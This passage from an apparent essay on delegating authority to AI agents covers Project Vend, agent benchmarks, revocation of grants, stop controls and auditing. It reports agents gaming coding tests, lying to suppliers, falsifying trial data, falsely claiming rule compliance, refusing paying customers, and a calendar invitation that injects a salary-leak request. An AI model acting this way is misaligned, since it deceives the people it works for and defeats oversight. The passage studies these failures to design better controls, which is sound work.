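In 2025 Anthropic put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office (*Project Vend*, 2025). Anthropic told the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits from a vending machine and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius chose the stock, suppliers and prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the machine for an hourly fee.

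The shop lost money over about a month. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave goods away, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days. The shop lost money because Claudius was bad at making a profit, the only goal in its instructions, and not because it gamed the measure.

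For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed how the shop worked. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers these changes:

| Change | Purpose or result |
|---|---|
| Claudius could always see what each item in stock had cost | Make sales at a loss less likely |
| It could collect payment before placing an order | Reduce the risk that a customer wouldn't pay |
| It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
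| A separate agent designed and sold branded goods | Many of these goods made a decent profit |
| Another agent acted as chief executive and set sales targets | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the research requirement among its most effective changes, and concludes that procedures and checklists matter. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the models and tools improved at the same time and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

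The chief executive seems to have been little help. Discounts fell, but refunds and credits cost the company the whole price of an item instead of part of it. This looks like the multitask problem, with generosity moving from discounts, which the company was watching, to refunds and credits, which it wasn't. A simpler explanation, which Anthropic suspects, is that training the models to be helpful made them too eager to please. The chief executive approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it. It also used the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, so it shared many of that agent's weaknesses.

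The agents' profit goal also did not specify what the law allowed. Both were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic withheld one important power from Claudius, the ability to pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person. That limit would not have kept the shop from losing its stock. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory.

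### Passing the test and missing the purpose

More capable agents can reach the measured result without doing what the principal wanted. People did this long before AI agents existed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly while it lasted. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

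Coding agents offer good evidence because they usually work to pass automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

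Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent scores well without doing the intended work. That label is too harsh, because an agent that isn't gaming the tests can also write two features that work separately but fail together. A company that relied on the visible tests would get the same result either way.

Human reviewers find a similar gap. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

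Deliberate exploitation has recently fallen in some models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined how agents had passed coding tasks in SWEBench Pro. One common exploit was to find the reference solution in the project's version history. The paper confirmed exploitation on 24% of the passed tasks it compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Fable 5, but 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

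Choosing an agent by its results can be risky. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. A company that looked only at passes would have preferred the older model. The test conditions weren't identical, so these figures don't rank the models reliably.

### Breaking rules to get the result

An agent can also achieve the outcome a company wanted by means the company would never have allowed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

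The final bank balance shows none of this. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so the balances also don't show that deceit was necessary. A company that rewards only profit can't tell whether its agent is like Astra or cheats suppliers.

Stronger pressure can lead agents to break explicit rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety limit. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called this a correction of data errors. The share of runs with violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%, depending on the model.

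Where the company writes a rule also matters. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office scenarios in which an agent could fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. They ran each task with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent to see the work through and used software that sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

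| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the agents falsely claimed to have complied in 60 and admitted the violation in 67.

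These averages cover 12 open models that behaved very differently. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and their agents couldn't ask anyone for approval. A company that gives its agent a way to ask may see fewer violations, but it should still list forbidden means in the grant itself rather than trust the agent to apply a handbook.

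### How many clean results show that harm is rare

Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios. A clean record is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence when it covers more scenarios.

Suppose each case has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, n must be so large that a rate of p would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

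(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so:

n ≈ 3 / p

With 40 clean cases, p is about 3/40, or 7.5%. Li and colleagues give a slightly higher limit, 8.81%, because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. They ran each scenario in two versions but count only 40 cases, because the two versions aren't independent.

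*Driving to Safety*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, uses the same rule to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile, and 3/p is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

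Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles on average, so they would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without causing one. California requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Even if cars drove that far without a crash, it would show only that they crash less often than about once every 17,000 miles.

An outcome grant makes the problem worse because it produces few cases. Showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than one case in 100 takes 300 cases without serious harm. A company that judges only the yearly result would need 300 years to collect that many, while one that inspects individual orders could do it in a few weeks. However, orders placed by one agent under the same instructions aren't fully independent.

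### Why revocation comes late

If an agent with a task grant orders something that isn't on the list, the company can revoke the grant that day. An agent whose job is to achieve the lowest cost over a year hasn't clearly failed until the year is over. By then it has spent the money, and the company may have to honour the contracts.

Poor early figures are also inconclusive. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Its supervisors hoped that the deficit came from setup costs, and a new café run by a person might well have similar figures.

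Mona's orders were more informative than its balance. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Anyone who checked the purchases could have seen the problem in the first weeks, but that would have meant judging Mona's actions as well as the outcome.

### Adding limits to the outcome

A company can reduce these risks with interim measures, reserves, liability and forbidden means. Each adds another unit of delegation, so the outcome then serves as a statement of purpose, much like a commander's intent.

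**Interim measures** turn one long outcome into a series of shorter tasks. The company could check costs and shortages every quarter and renew the grant only if both are acceptable. An agent can game these checks too, for example by delaying a toner order until the day after the quarter ends. Office managers could count the stock on days the agent can't predict, following the example of Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests.

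**Reserves** limit the damage while the company waits for the result. It could release $15,000 of the $60,000 each quarter and hold back enough to buy supplies elsewhere if the agent fails. This is a cumulative limit on a class of actions, namely payments and commitments to pay.

**Liability** gives someone a reason to prevent failure. For example, the agent's supplier might agree to refund its fee or pay for shortages. Like an agent-wide grant, such a contract has to identify the agent and its version and specify who may change the agent. It works best for losses that are easy to price. A supplier that pays only for measured failures has little reason to prevent others.

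**Forbidden means** are kinds of action that the agent may never take, however much they would help. Software can enforce some of these bans, but someone has to read a sample of the agent's emails to check that it isn't misleading vendors.

Rules like these can also lead an agent to refuse useful work. Make Me a Million-Bench required businesses to deliver within 24 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra applied this so literally that it turned away paying customers, including one whose order it could have delivered in time. When an agent refuses work the company would have wanted, the company should make the rule more precise before considering whether to remove it.

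## Withdrawing authority

Budgets, bans and quarterly checks limit what an agent can do while its grant lasts, but a company must also be able to end the grant early. The agent may have lied to vendors, or the company's plans may have changed. Surapani and colleagues would also revoke authority when someone removes a tool or changes the agent's model or instructions, when a credential leaks, or when the agent's requests start to look abnormal.

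Suppose the lease on the new branch office falls through in May. The head of facilities wants to end the task grant for equipping it, but the purchasing agent has already passed some of the work to other agents and sent orders to vendors. Ending the grant takes six steps:

1. Name the grant. She withdraws the permission to equip the branch office, and leaves the purchasing agent free to buy paper for the other offices.
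2. Stop new authority. The system that issues permissions refuses to create, renew or pass on any permission under the grant.
3. Block effects where they would occur. The payment system, the mail server and the vendors' ordering services refuse requests that rely on the grant.
4. Account for work already sent out. Someone finds every order, reservation, queued message and scheduled job made under the grant, cancels whatever they still can, and records what happened to the rest.
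5. Preserve work that rests on another valid grant.
6. Confirm that nothing more can happen under the old grant, or record what remains uncertain.

If she tried to account for outstanding work before stopping new authority, the list could keep growing while she checked it.

### Naming the right grant

Suppose the head of facilities and the head of IT each authorize the same agent to arrange deliveries. A common way to revoke a grant is a cascade, which cuts off the agent that received the grant and every agent below it. If the head of facilities triggers a cascade, the agent also stops working for the head of IT, who never withdrew authorization.

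*VERA* replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows and found 320 cases in which a cascade would have cut off a shared agent that still had another valid grant. The runs repeated 25 set-ups 20 times each, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. A cascade can also revoke too little if an agent has passed work to another organisation, because a cascade that covers only the company's own systems won't reach the agent there.

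Under *VERA*'s rule, an agent loses authority only when no valid chain of grants still connects it to a principal. As a formula, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

G is the map of who granted authority to whom, and R is the set of grants that someone is withdrawing. The function reach returns every agent that has such a chain, and \ means "without".

Withdrawals made at the same time have to go into R together. If the heads of facilities and IT both withdraw their grants on Monday, software that processes each withdrawal separately will treat the other grant as still supporting the delivery agent each time, and will leave the agent active with no valid grant.

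The company can apply this rule only if it keeps a record of who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export shortly before the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export has to stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but may go ahead if the organisation had also granted the agent permission directly. A list of current permissions would have looked the same in both cases. For a similar reason, Surapani and colleagues would mark a withdrawn identity as suspended or retired rather than delete it.

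### The cancelled order that still goes through

Zhu and Wang's example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* of a cancelled job that still takes effect can be adapted to the branch office. A piece of software, the worker, confirms orders with vendors under two grants, one for the branch office and one for routine supplies. Under the branch-office grant, the purchasing agent reserves 12 desks with a furniture maker and queues a message telling the worker to confirm them. The head of facilities then cancels the task and sees three encouraging signs:

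| Sign | What it establishes | Why the desks can still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | The queue already holds the message |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The worker has its own credential, and the furniture maker has already accepted the reservation |
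| The agent's program exits | One program has ended | The worker runs on another computer |

The worker then reads the message and confirms the reservation, and the company has to pay for 12 desks with no office to put them in.

Deleting the worker would also stop the routine supplies, but leaving it running could let it confirm the desks under the routine-supplies grant.

Zhu and Wang's proposed remedy starts with a "cut". The company's ledger permanently retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can issue or pass on authority under it. Each service where an effect can become final then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses any request relying on the retired version. The cut alone wouldn't stop the desks, because the message and the reservation already exist. The furniture maker's ordering service would accept the confirmation until it installed its fence.

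If the confirmation arrives before the fence, the order stands, and the service must issue a receipt so that someone can deal with the order. The company also has to account for messages in transit between systems, because the purchasing agent's outbox and the worker's queue could both look empty while a message was travelling between them. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore matches each message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired.

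The worker can carry on with routine supplies throughout. It may continue an item from the retired grant only if a new decision finds that the routine-supplies grant covers exactly the same operation on its own. That grant might cover a box of paper but not made-to-measure desks. If an order had needed both grants from the start, retiring either one would stop it.

This works only if the company has registered every path through which the grant can have an effect, including queues, scheduled jobs and vendor connections. If the furniture maker also takes orders by email and that path isn't registered, the company could receive confirmation that the job had stopped while an emailed order was still going through. Each service on the list must also be able to refuse old requests or show what happened to them, and a small furniture maker may not be able to do either.

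Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, and all of them ended as predicted. The late effect got through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. A cut with a fence blocked the effect in both of its cases, and the fence also held after a restart and against a program working from out-of-date records. This is good evidence that the fence makes the difference, but all the tests ran on a local ledger with no outside provider, network request or payment. Zhu and Wang reasoned through token revocation and process exit but didn't measure them.

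### Why "cannot tell" is a separate answer

Zhu and Wang's protocol can end in three ways. "Stopped" requires proof that every registered path is closed. "Not stopped" requires evidence of a particular open path, such as an unread message in the queue. "Cannot tell" covers missing or conflicting evidence, for example when a vendor doesn't reply, and waiting alone never changes it to "stopped". A known open path outweighs missing evidence, so one unread message means "not stopped" even if three vendors have yet to answer.

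Suppose the company's purchasing agent sends an order for 12 desks, the connection drops before the furniture maker replies, and the company then revokes the grant. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revocation blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the vendor completed the original request. If the company records the order as stopped and buys 12 desks for another office instead, it may receive 24. If it records the order as completed, it may count on desks that nobody is making. It should ask the furniture maker before recording either outcome.

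A receiver can acknowledge a revocation that never reaches the programs meant to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) showed this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They sent a revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it to four gateways, the programs that allow or refuse an agent's requests. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one from forwarding it. In all 30 rounds, 112 of 225 later requests still took effect. The researchers had assigned those 112 requests to the four gateways that never got the message, so the proportion isn't a failure rate for real systems.

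They also ran the test with a live agent that chose its own next steps. When every gateway received the revocation, none of the agent's later requests took effect, but the agent caused 145 effects when some gateways missed it.

Liu and colleagues then prove that a monitor can't solve this by studying the receivers more closely. Every gateway might block the agent, or one gateway might never receive the revocation and let a request through. The evidence from the receivers is identical in both cases, so a monitor that has only this evidence must give the same answer in both, and if it answers "complete", it is wrong in the second.

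The head of facilities therefore needs evidence from the places where the orders would appear. She could check the payment system for orders dated after the revocation, ask each vendor whether it received any, and place a harmless test order under the old grant to see whether the ordering system rejects it.

### Stop buttons that don't stop everything

Many companies rely on the stop and approval controls in an agent framework, a software kit for building agents. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks against four promises that a user would reasonably infer from the controls' names and documentation. The frameworks were LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph.

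| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| While a person is deciding, no controlled action takes effect | All five frameworks that ask before acting broke it |
| A rejected action never takes effect | The same five broke it, because the action could already have happened |
| Resuming after a pause doesn't repeat an action | Both versions of LangGraph broke it, three frameworks kept it, and CrewAI has no result |
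| After a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect | All six broke it in at least one set-up |

No framework kept all four promises. CrewAI avoided breaking the promises about approval and rejection only because it collects a person's feedback after the action.

The approval failure occurs when an agent proposes several actions in one step. The framework pauses the action that is waiting for approval but carries out the others. For example, the purchasing agent might request approval for a desk order and email the floor plan to the vendor in the same step. The head of facilities may reject the order because she distrusts the vendor, but the vendor will already have the floor plan.

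Whether cancellation worked could depend on details that a user would never see. In the Python version of LangGraph, it stopped a tool written in a form that the program could interrupt, but not one that did the same job on a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. The OpenAI kit handled one such problem better, by not allowing a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

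*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a similar failure in Crewroom, Joshi's own program for running agents. When the user interrupted a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials.

Khan's framework tests used scripted actions and no AI model, so they don't show how often a real agent would trigger the approval failure. To find out whether one could, he ran four models through LangGraph, 300 times each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while approval was pending:

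| Model | Runs with the failure, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Khan had picked three tasks that tended to cause the problem, and newer models may plan their actions differently. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, he looked at 71 groups of actions that each included one needing approval. None combined that action with a harmless lookup, the pattern he had been testing, but GPT-4o proposed two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 groups.

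Models that look things up before acting one step at a time will rarely expose the gap, but a company shouldn't rely on this behavior, because its next model may do more in parallel. Khan suggests a separate gate that holds every action until someone decides. With this gate, none of the 1,200 runs had the failure. The gate works only if every action passes through it, much as Zhu and Wang's remedy works only for registered paths.

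### Revocation or expiry

A company can revoke an agent's credential by telling every service to refuse it. Alternatively, it can issue credentials that last a few minutes and stop renewing them when it wants the agent to stop, which doesn't require notifying anyone. A credential can also expire after a set number of uses.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares how much an agent can do after the company decides to stop it. The last column covers a simulated agent that makes 100 requests a second. In the simulation, messages take 5 seconds to arrive, credentials with a time limit last 60 seconds, and credentials with a usage limit allow 50 requests.

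| Method | Most requests after the decision to stop | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Active revocation | Agent's speed × network delay | 500 |
| Timed expiry | Agent's speed × life of the credential | 6,000 |
| Limit on uses | The number of uses allowed | 50 |

The simulation assumes the formulas, so it can only confirm them, but the comparison is still useful. A delay in withdrawing authority that hardly matters with a human buyer can let software make thousands of requests. A limit on uses caps the number of requests however fast the agent works. But the limit applies to each credential, so ten subagents with 50 uses each could make 500 requests. At $500 an order, even one credential with 50 uses allows $25,000 of purchases, so a purchasing agent needs a spending limit too.

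Active revocation looks better than timed expiry here because every message arrives. But Parakhin warns that if the company waits for each agent to confirm, one offline agent can hold up the whole process or keep its access. With an expiring credential, even an offline agent eventually loses its authority.

Expiry can also carry a revocation down a chain of agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which last only as long as the agent above keeps proving that it is still running. If the company switches off the purchasing agent, the furniture agent's authority soon lapses too. The delay depends on how often the proof is required and how accurate the clocks are.

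Short expiry times can let an outage stop legitimate work. If credentials last ten minutes and the server that renews them fails for an hour, every agent will be idle for at least 50 minutes. Two-hour credentials would survive the outage, but would let an agent keep working for up to two hours after its authority is withdrawn.

Active revocation has a similar problem when a service can't find out whether a grant is still valid. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a proposed control system for agents that manage computer infrastructure, then refuses all high-consequence actions. A company could likewise hold desk orders during an outage but still let the agent order a small amount of paper each day. As with a driverless car's minimal risk condition, the company should also decide beforehand who finishes any cancellation the agent has begun.

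For most purchasing, it makes sense to combine revocation with expiry. The company can send a revocation immediately, and if an agent or service misses it, the authority still ends when it expires.

### What a late stop can cost

The company can work out in advance how much money it could lose between an agent's first bad order and the end of its authority:

exposure ≤ spending limit per day × days to notice and stop + commitments in flight

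The count of days ends when every system refuses the agent's orders and vendors know that its authority has ended. Until vendors know, the company may have to pay for orders the agent places after that point, because the agent may still have apparent authority. Commitments in flight are effects already under way that could still cost money and haven't yet counted against the limit, such as reservations, scheduled orders or the remaining months of a subscription. If the limit counts each commitment in full when the agent makes it, this term will be small.

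Suppose the agent may spend $2,000 a day and has $3,000 in outstanding commitments. The office manager reviews its orders every Friday and needs a day to stop it. The agent could therefore spend for eight days before it is stopped, and the company could lose 8 × $2,000 + $3,000, or $19,000. Daily reviews would cut this to $7,000, because the agent could spend for only two days. Keeping the weekly review but lowering the limit to $500 a day would do the same. A rolling limit of $10,000 over 30 days would cap new spending at $10,000, for a total possible loss of $13,000.

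The calculation assumes that software outside the agent enforces the limit and that the limit covers any 24-hour period. If the limit resets at midnight instead, the company should count every calendar day on which the fault is active. The number of days it takes to notice the fault is the hardest figure to estimate. A weekly review catches a fault within seven days only if the office manager recognises a bad order the first time she sees it.

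The bound also covers only money. If the agent has saved a copy of a confidential floor plan, revoking its access to the original prevents future reads but doesn't affect the copy. Zhou and Zhang would add separate controls on how the agent may use and share information it has already stored.

### Comparing the four units

The unit of delegation determines what the company can single out to stop, and how much else it has to stop as well.

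| Unit | What the company can name | How fast it can stop | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One identity | Quickly, once every service refuses the agent's credentials | All the agent's other work, including any cancellations in progress |
| Task | One job and the permissions issued for it | Quickly for new steps, but more slowly for work with subagents and vendors | Little, if each permission is tied to the task |
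| Action class | An effect, a target or both, such as orders from one vendor | Fastest where a single system handles the whole class | Every task that needs the same kind of action |
| Outcome | A goal, which no system can block | Slowest, because failure appears late and contracts continue | Nothing if only the goal ends, but all the work towards it if the company withdraws the means |

Switching off a whole agent is the simplest choice in an emergency, but it won't necessarily stop messages already in a queue or subagents that have their own credentials. Cutting off the underlying model has the same weakness. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) offers an "AI Kill Switch" that controls access to models, but has yet to build coordinated containment of agents on top of it.

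A task grant makes work easier to stop cleanly, provided that every order, message and subagent's permission carries the task's identifier. Without those labels, someone has to work out by hand which of the agent's orders were for the branch office. The grant can also end automatically with the work, as PORTICO's temporary grants do, which leaves the company fewer permissions to revoke.

Withdrawing one class of action suits a fault that the company can describe but hasn't yet explained. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, tested this in a smart home. A planning agent produced a faulty schedule, and an assistant that controlled a desk lamp read it. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never used the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The figures are averages over five runs:

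| What the researchers stopped | Faulty lamp commands after the alert | Valid commands from the automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| The faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 10 |
| All commands to devices | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant's permission to control the lamp | 0 | 10 |

Stopping the source was no better than doing nothing, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Revoking the lamp permission prevented every faulty command without affecting the automation agent, but the assistant still gave people about 33 answers affected by the bad schedule. Shutting down the assistant's whole team prevented both the faulty commands and those answers, but people got no correct answers either.

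Even a narrow stop takes time to arrive. Zhan and colleagues found that a command could take about 2.3 seconds to reach their busiest site. That was soon enough for the lamp, because the next faulty command was typically more than seven seconds away, but a fast purchasing agent could place many orders in that time.

The company can narrow a class further by naming a target, such as one hacked vendor, much as an emergency geofence closes a few streets to driverless cars. But the block has to cover every way of achieving the same effect. Otherwise, when the ordering system rejects an order, the agent may send it through a web form.

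When a company delegates an outcome to an agent, it can't end the arrangement by revoking a single permission. If the head of facilities withdraws the instruction to keep four offices stocked at the lowest cost, the agent no longer has a reason to buy supplies, but its payment card still works and its contracts still run. She has to cancel the card, take over the contracts and find another way to supply the offices.

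## Auditing what was done under a grant

After the head of facilities has stopped an agent, she may still want to know whether it kept to its grant. An audit can also start with a complaint about one purchase. Suppose that on 12 May, while equipping the branch office, the purchasing agent ordered six toner cartridges for the head office. They cost $174, about $36 less than usual, and the agent charged them to the branch office's budget. The branch manager objects, and the company gives the case to an auditor who neither wrote the grant nor runs the agent.

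### The auditor's procedure

The auditor looks at the other orders under the same grant too, because the toner may be part of a pattern. She takes six steps:

1. Obtain the grant as it stood at the time. She needs the version in force on 12 May and any one-time approvals.
2. List every action under it. She starts from records that the agent doesn't write, such as bank statements, invoices and the mail server's log, and compares them with the agent's log in both directions. An invoice without a log entry means that the log is incomplete. A log entry without an invoice may describe an order that never went through.
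3. Select cases. Software can check the price and vendor of every order. For conditions that need judgement, she reads a random sample, plus any orders that nobody can undo, that fall just under a limit, or that went through after a refusal.
4. Compare each case with the grant. She asks whether the agent had authority at the moment it acted, and whether its orders together stayed within the total.
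5. Trace responsibility from the order back through each agent to the person who gave the authority.
6. Report breaches and near-breaches.

By the 3/p rule, she can't conclude from a small sample without breaches that breaches are rare.

She should also decide what counts as a breach before she reads any records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows this rule from professional auditing. An auditor can check a claim about an agent only if someone has specified the version of the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. If they were left open, the agent's owner could decide in June that "equip the branch office" had included toner for the head office all along.

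Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action complied. One proven breach contradicts the claim. The evidence supports it only if the auditor can show that she has a record of every action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor narrows this claim to emails sent in March with attachments. Each of these needed a permission that a person had approved beforehand for that recipient and file. She has logs from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that all outgoing mail passes through.

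| What the logs contain | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three agree on the recipient and file, and a person approved the permission before sending | Complied |
| The agent logged a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the complete permission log has no matching permission | Breach |
| No surviving record has a permission, and the permission log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
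| The gateway sent four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

The unapproved email alone contradicts the firm's claim. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping fault, because permission may well have been given.

In a near-breach, an AI system tries to exceed its grant, but a control or a person stops it in time. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and email it, but the surrounding software blocks both actions because the user had delegated only reading the calendar. Nothing leaks, but an auditor who sees the blocked actions learns that an outsider can steer the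 assistant.

Refusals also help explain the actions that follow them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

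Near-breaches seem to be common. TechInformed reports that in a survey of 202 IT and security decision-makers, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or access, and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm. The survey was done for Cequence, a company that sells security for AI agents.

### What to record for each unit

The auditor needs different facts for each unit of delegation:

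- For an agent-wide grant, she needs the agent's identity and version. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model and of the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, as well as the scope of its credentials.
- For a task grant, she needs the purpose, the list of permitted purchases, and the time at which the task closed, with the name of whoever confirmed it. An order placed the day after closure is a breach even if the item is on the list.
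- For a class grant, she needs the class that the system assigned, the evidence for it, and the running total at that moment. If she sees only the label "returnable", she can't discover that the label was wrong.
- For an outcome grant, she needs the measure, the data behind it and the name of whoever took it. If the agent calculated its own savings, she has to recalculate them from invoices.

One log entry can hold enough for all four. The entry for the toner might look like this:

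| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and writer | 12 May, 14:03:27, written by the ordering system | All units |
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent, version 3, using its own credentials | Agent |
| Chain of authority | Head of facilities to purchasing agent | All units |
| Grant relied on | Branch-office grant, version 2 | All units |
| Task | Equip the branch office; still open; closes when the office manager signs for the last delivery | Task |
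| Action | Order six toner cartridges for $174, delivered to the head office | All units |
| Class and evidence | Returnable supplies under $200; approved vendor; return period taken from the vendor's signed terms | Action class |
| Running total | $6,310 of $10,000 over 30 days | Action class |
| Outcome measure | Yearly cost of supplies, which the finance team calculates from invoices | Outcome |
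| Checks | Vendor, price and return period passed; nobody checked the branch-office list | All units |
| Earlier entry | Number 4471, the agent's search for toner | All units |

Deliveries, returns and cancellations go in later entries with the same order number. A log that ended with the order could miss what happened next, as a driverless car's crash recorder can.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format leaves out even one fact that a rule depends on, an auditor can't determine whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains. For example, if the ordering system never recorded delivery addresses, the auditor couldn't tell which office the toner was for.

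### The toner order under each unit

If the company had written only one kind of grant, the auditor's verdict on the toner would depend on which kind it was.

| Unit | Verdict on the toner | What the auditor still can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Complied, because the approved version placed the order using access it was meant to have, and stayed under its ceiling | Whether anyone needed the toner |
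| Task | Breach, because toner isn't on the list and the order was for another office | Whether the breach did the company any harm |
| Action class | Complied, because the toner was a returnable supply under $200 from an approved vendor, and the total was within its limit | Which job the toner was for, and whether the company needed it |
| Outcome | None yet, because the saving helps but the finance team measures cost over the whole year | Whether the agent used acceptable means, unless the grant forbids particular ones |

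The auditor can learn the most about whether the company wanted a purchase from a task grant, but she may have to interpret its purpose. Class grants are the easiest to audit, since software can compare every order with the rule. An agent-wide grant mainly lets her confirm who acted. Under an outcome grant, she can check the yearly cost quite accurately but has no standard for judging any single order.

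When several grants are in force at once, the auditor should judge the order against the grant named in the log entry. Here that is the branch-office grant, so the toner order was a breach, even though a class grant would have allowed it. If any valid grant could excuse an order afterwards, the agent's owner could always choose the most lenient one, and the branch-office list would no longer limit what the agent orders.

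The breach is still minor. The auditor could recommend moving the charge to the head office's budget and making the ordering system check the list. The $36 saving is a good reason for the head of facilities to ratify this one order, but the saving didn't authorize the agent to place it.

### How audits fail

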